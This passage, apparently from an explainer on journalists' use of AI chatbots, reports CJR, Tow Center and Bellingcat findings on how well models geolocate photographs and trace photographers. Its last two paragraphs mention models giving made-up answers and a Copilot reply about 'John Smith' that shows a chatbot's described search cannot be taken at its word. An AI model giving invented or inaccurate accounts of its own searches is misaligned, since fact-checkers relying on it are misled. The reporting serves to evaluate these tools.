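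Models help most with working out where a photograph was taken. Foeke Postma, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told CJR that their answers sometimes include details he might miss. Most of the models in the Tow Center test could read blurred signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact spot. This is especially useful for a new photograph that no search engine has indexed.

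AI models vary in how well they identify where a photograph was taken. In 2025, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* compared models on the staff's own holiday photographs. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only model to identify a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, and even its more expensive versions placed the beach in France. Most of the models sometimes gave made-up answers.

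Mike Caulfield, who studies online information, told CJR that a model's reasoning is often "just a first draft". The model can suggest a town, a street or a search term, which a fact-checker can then compare with maps and other photographs. The Tow Center's results give less reason to rely on models to trace the photographer, and Copilot's reply about "John Smith" shows why someone has to repeat any search a chatbot describes.
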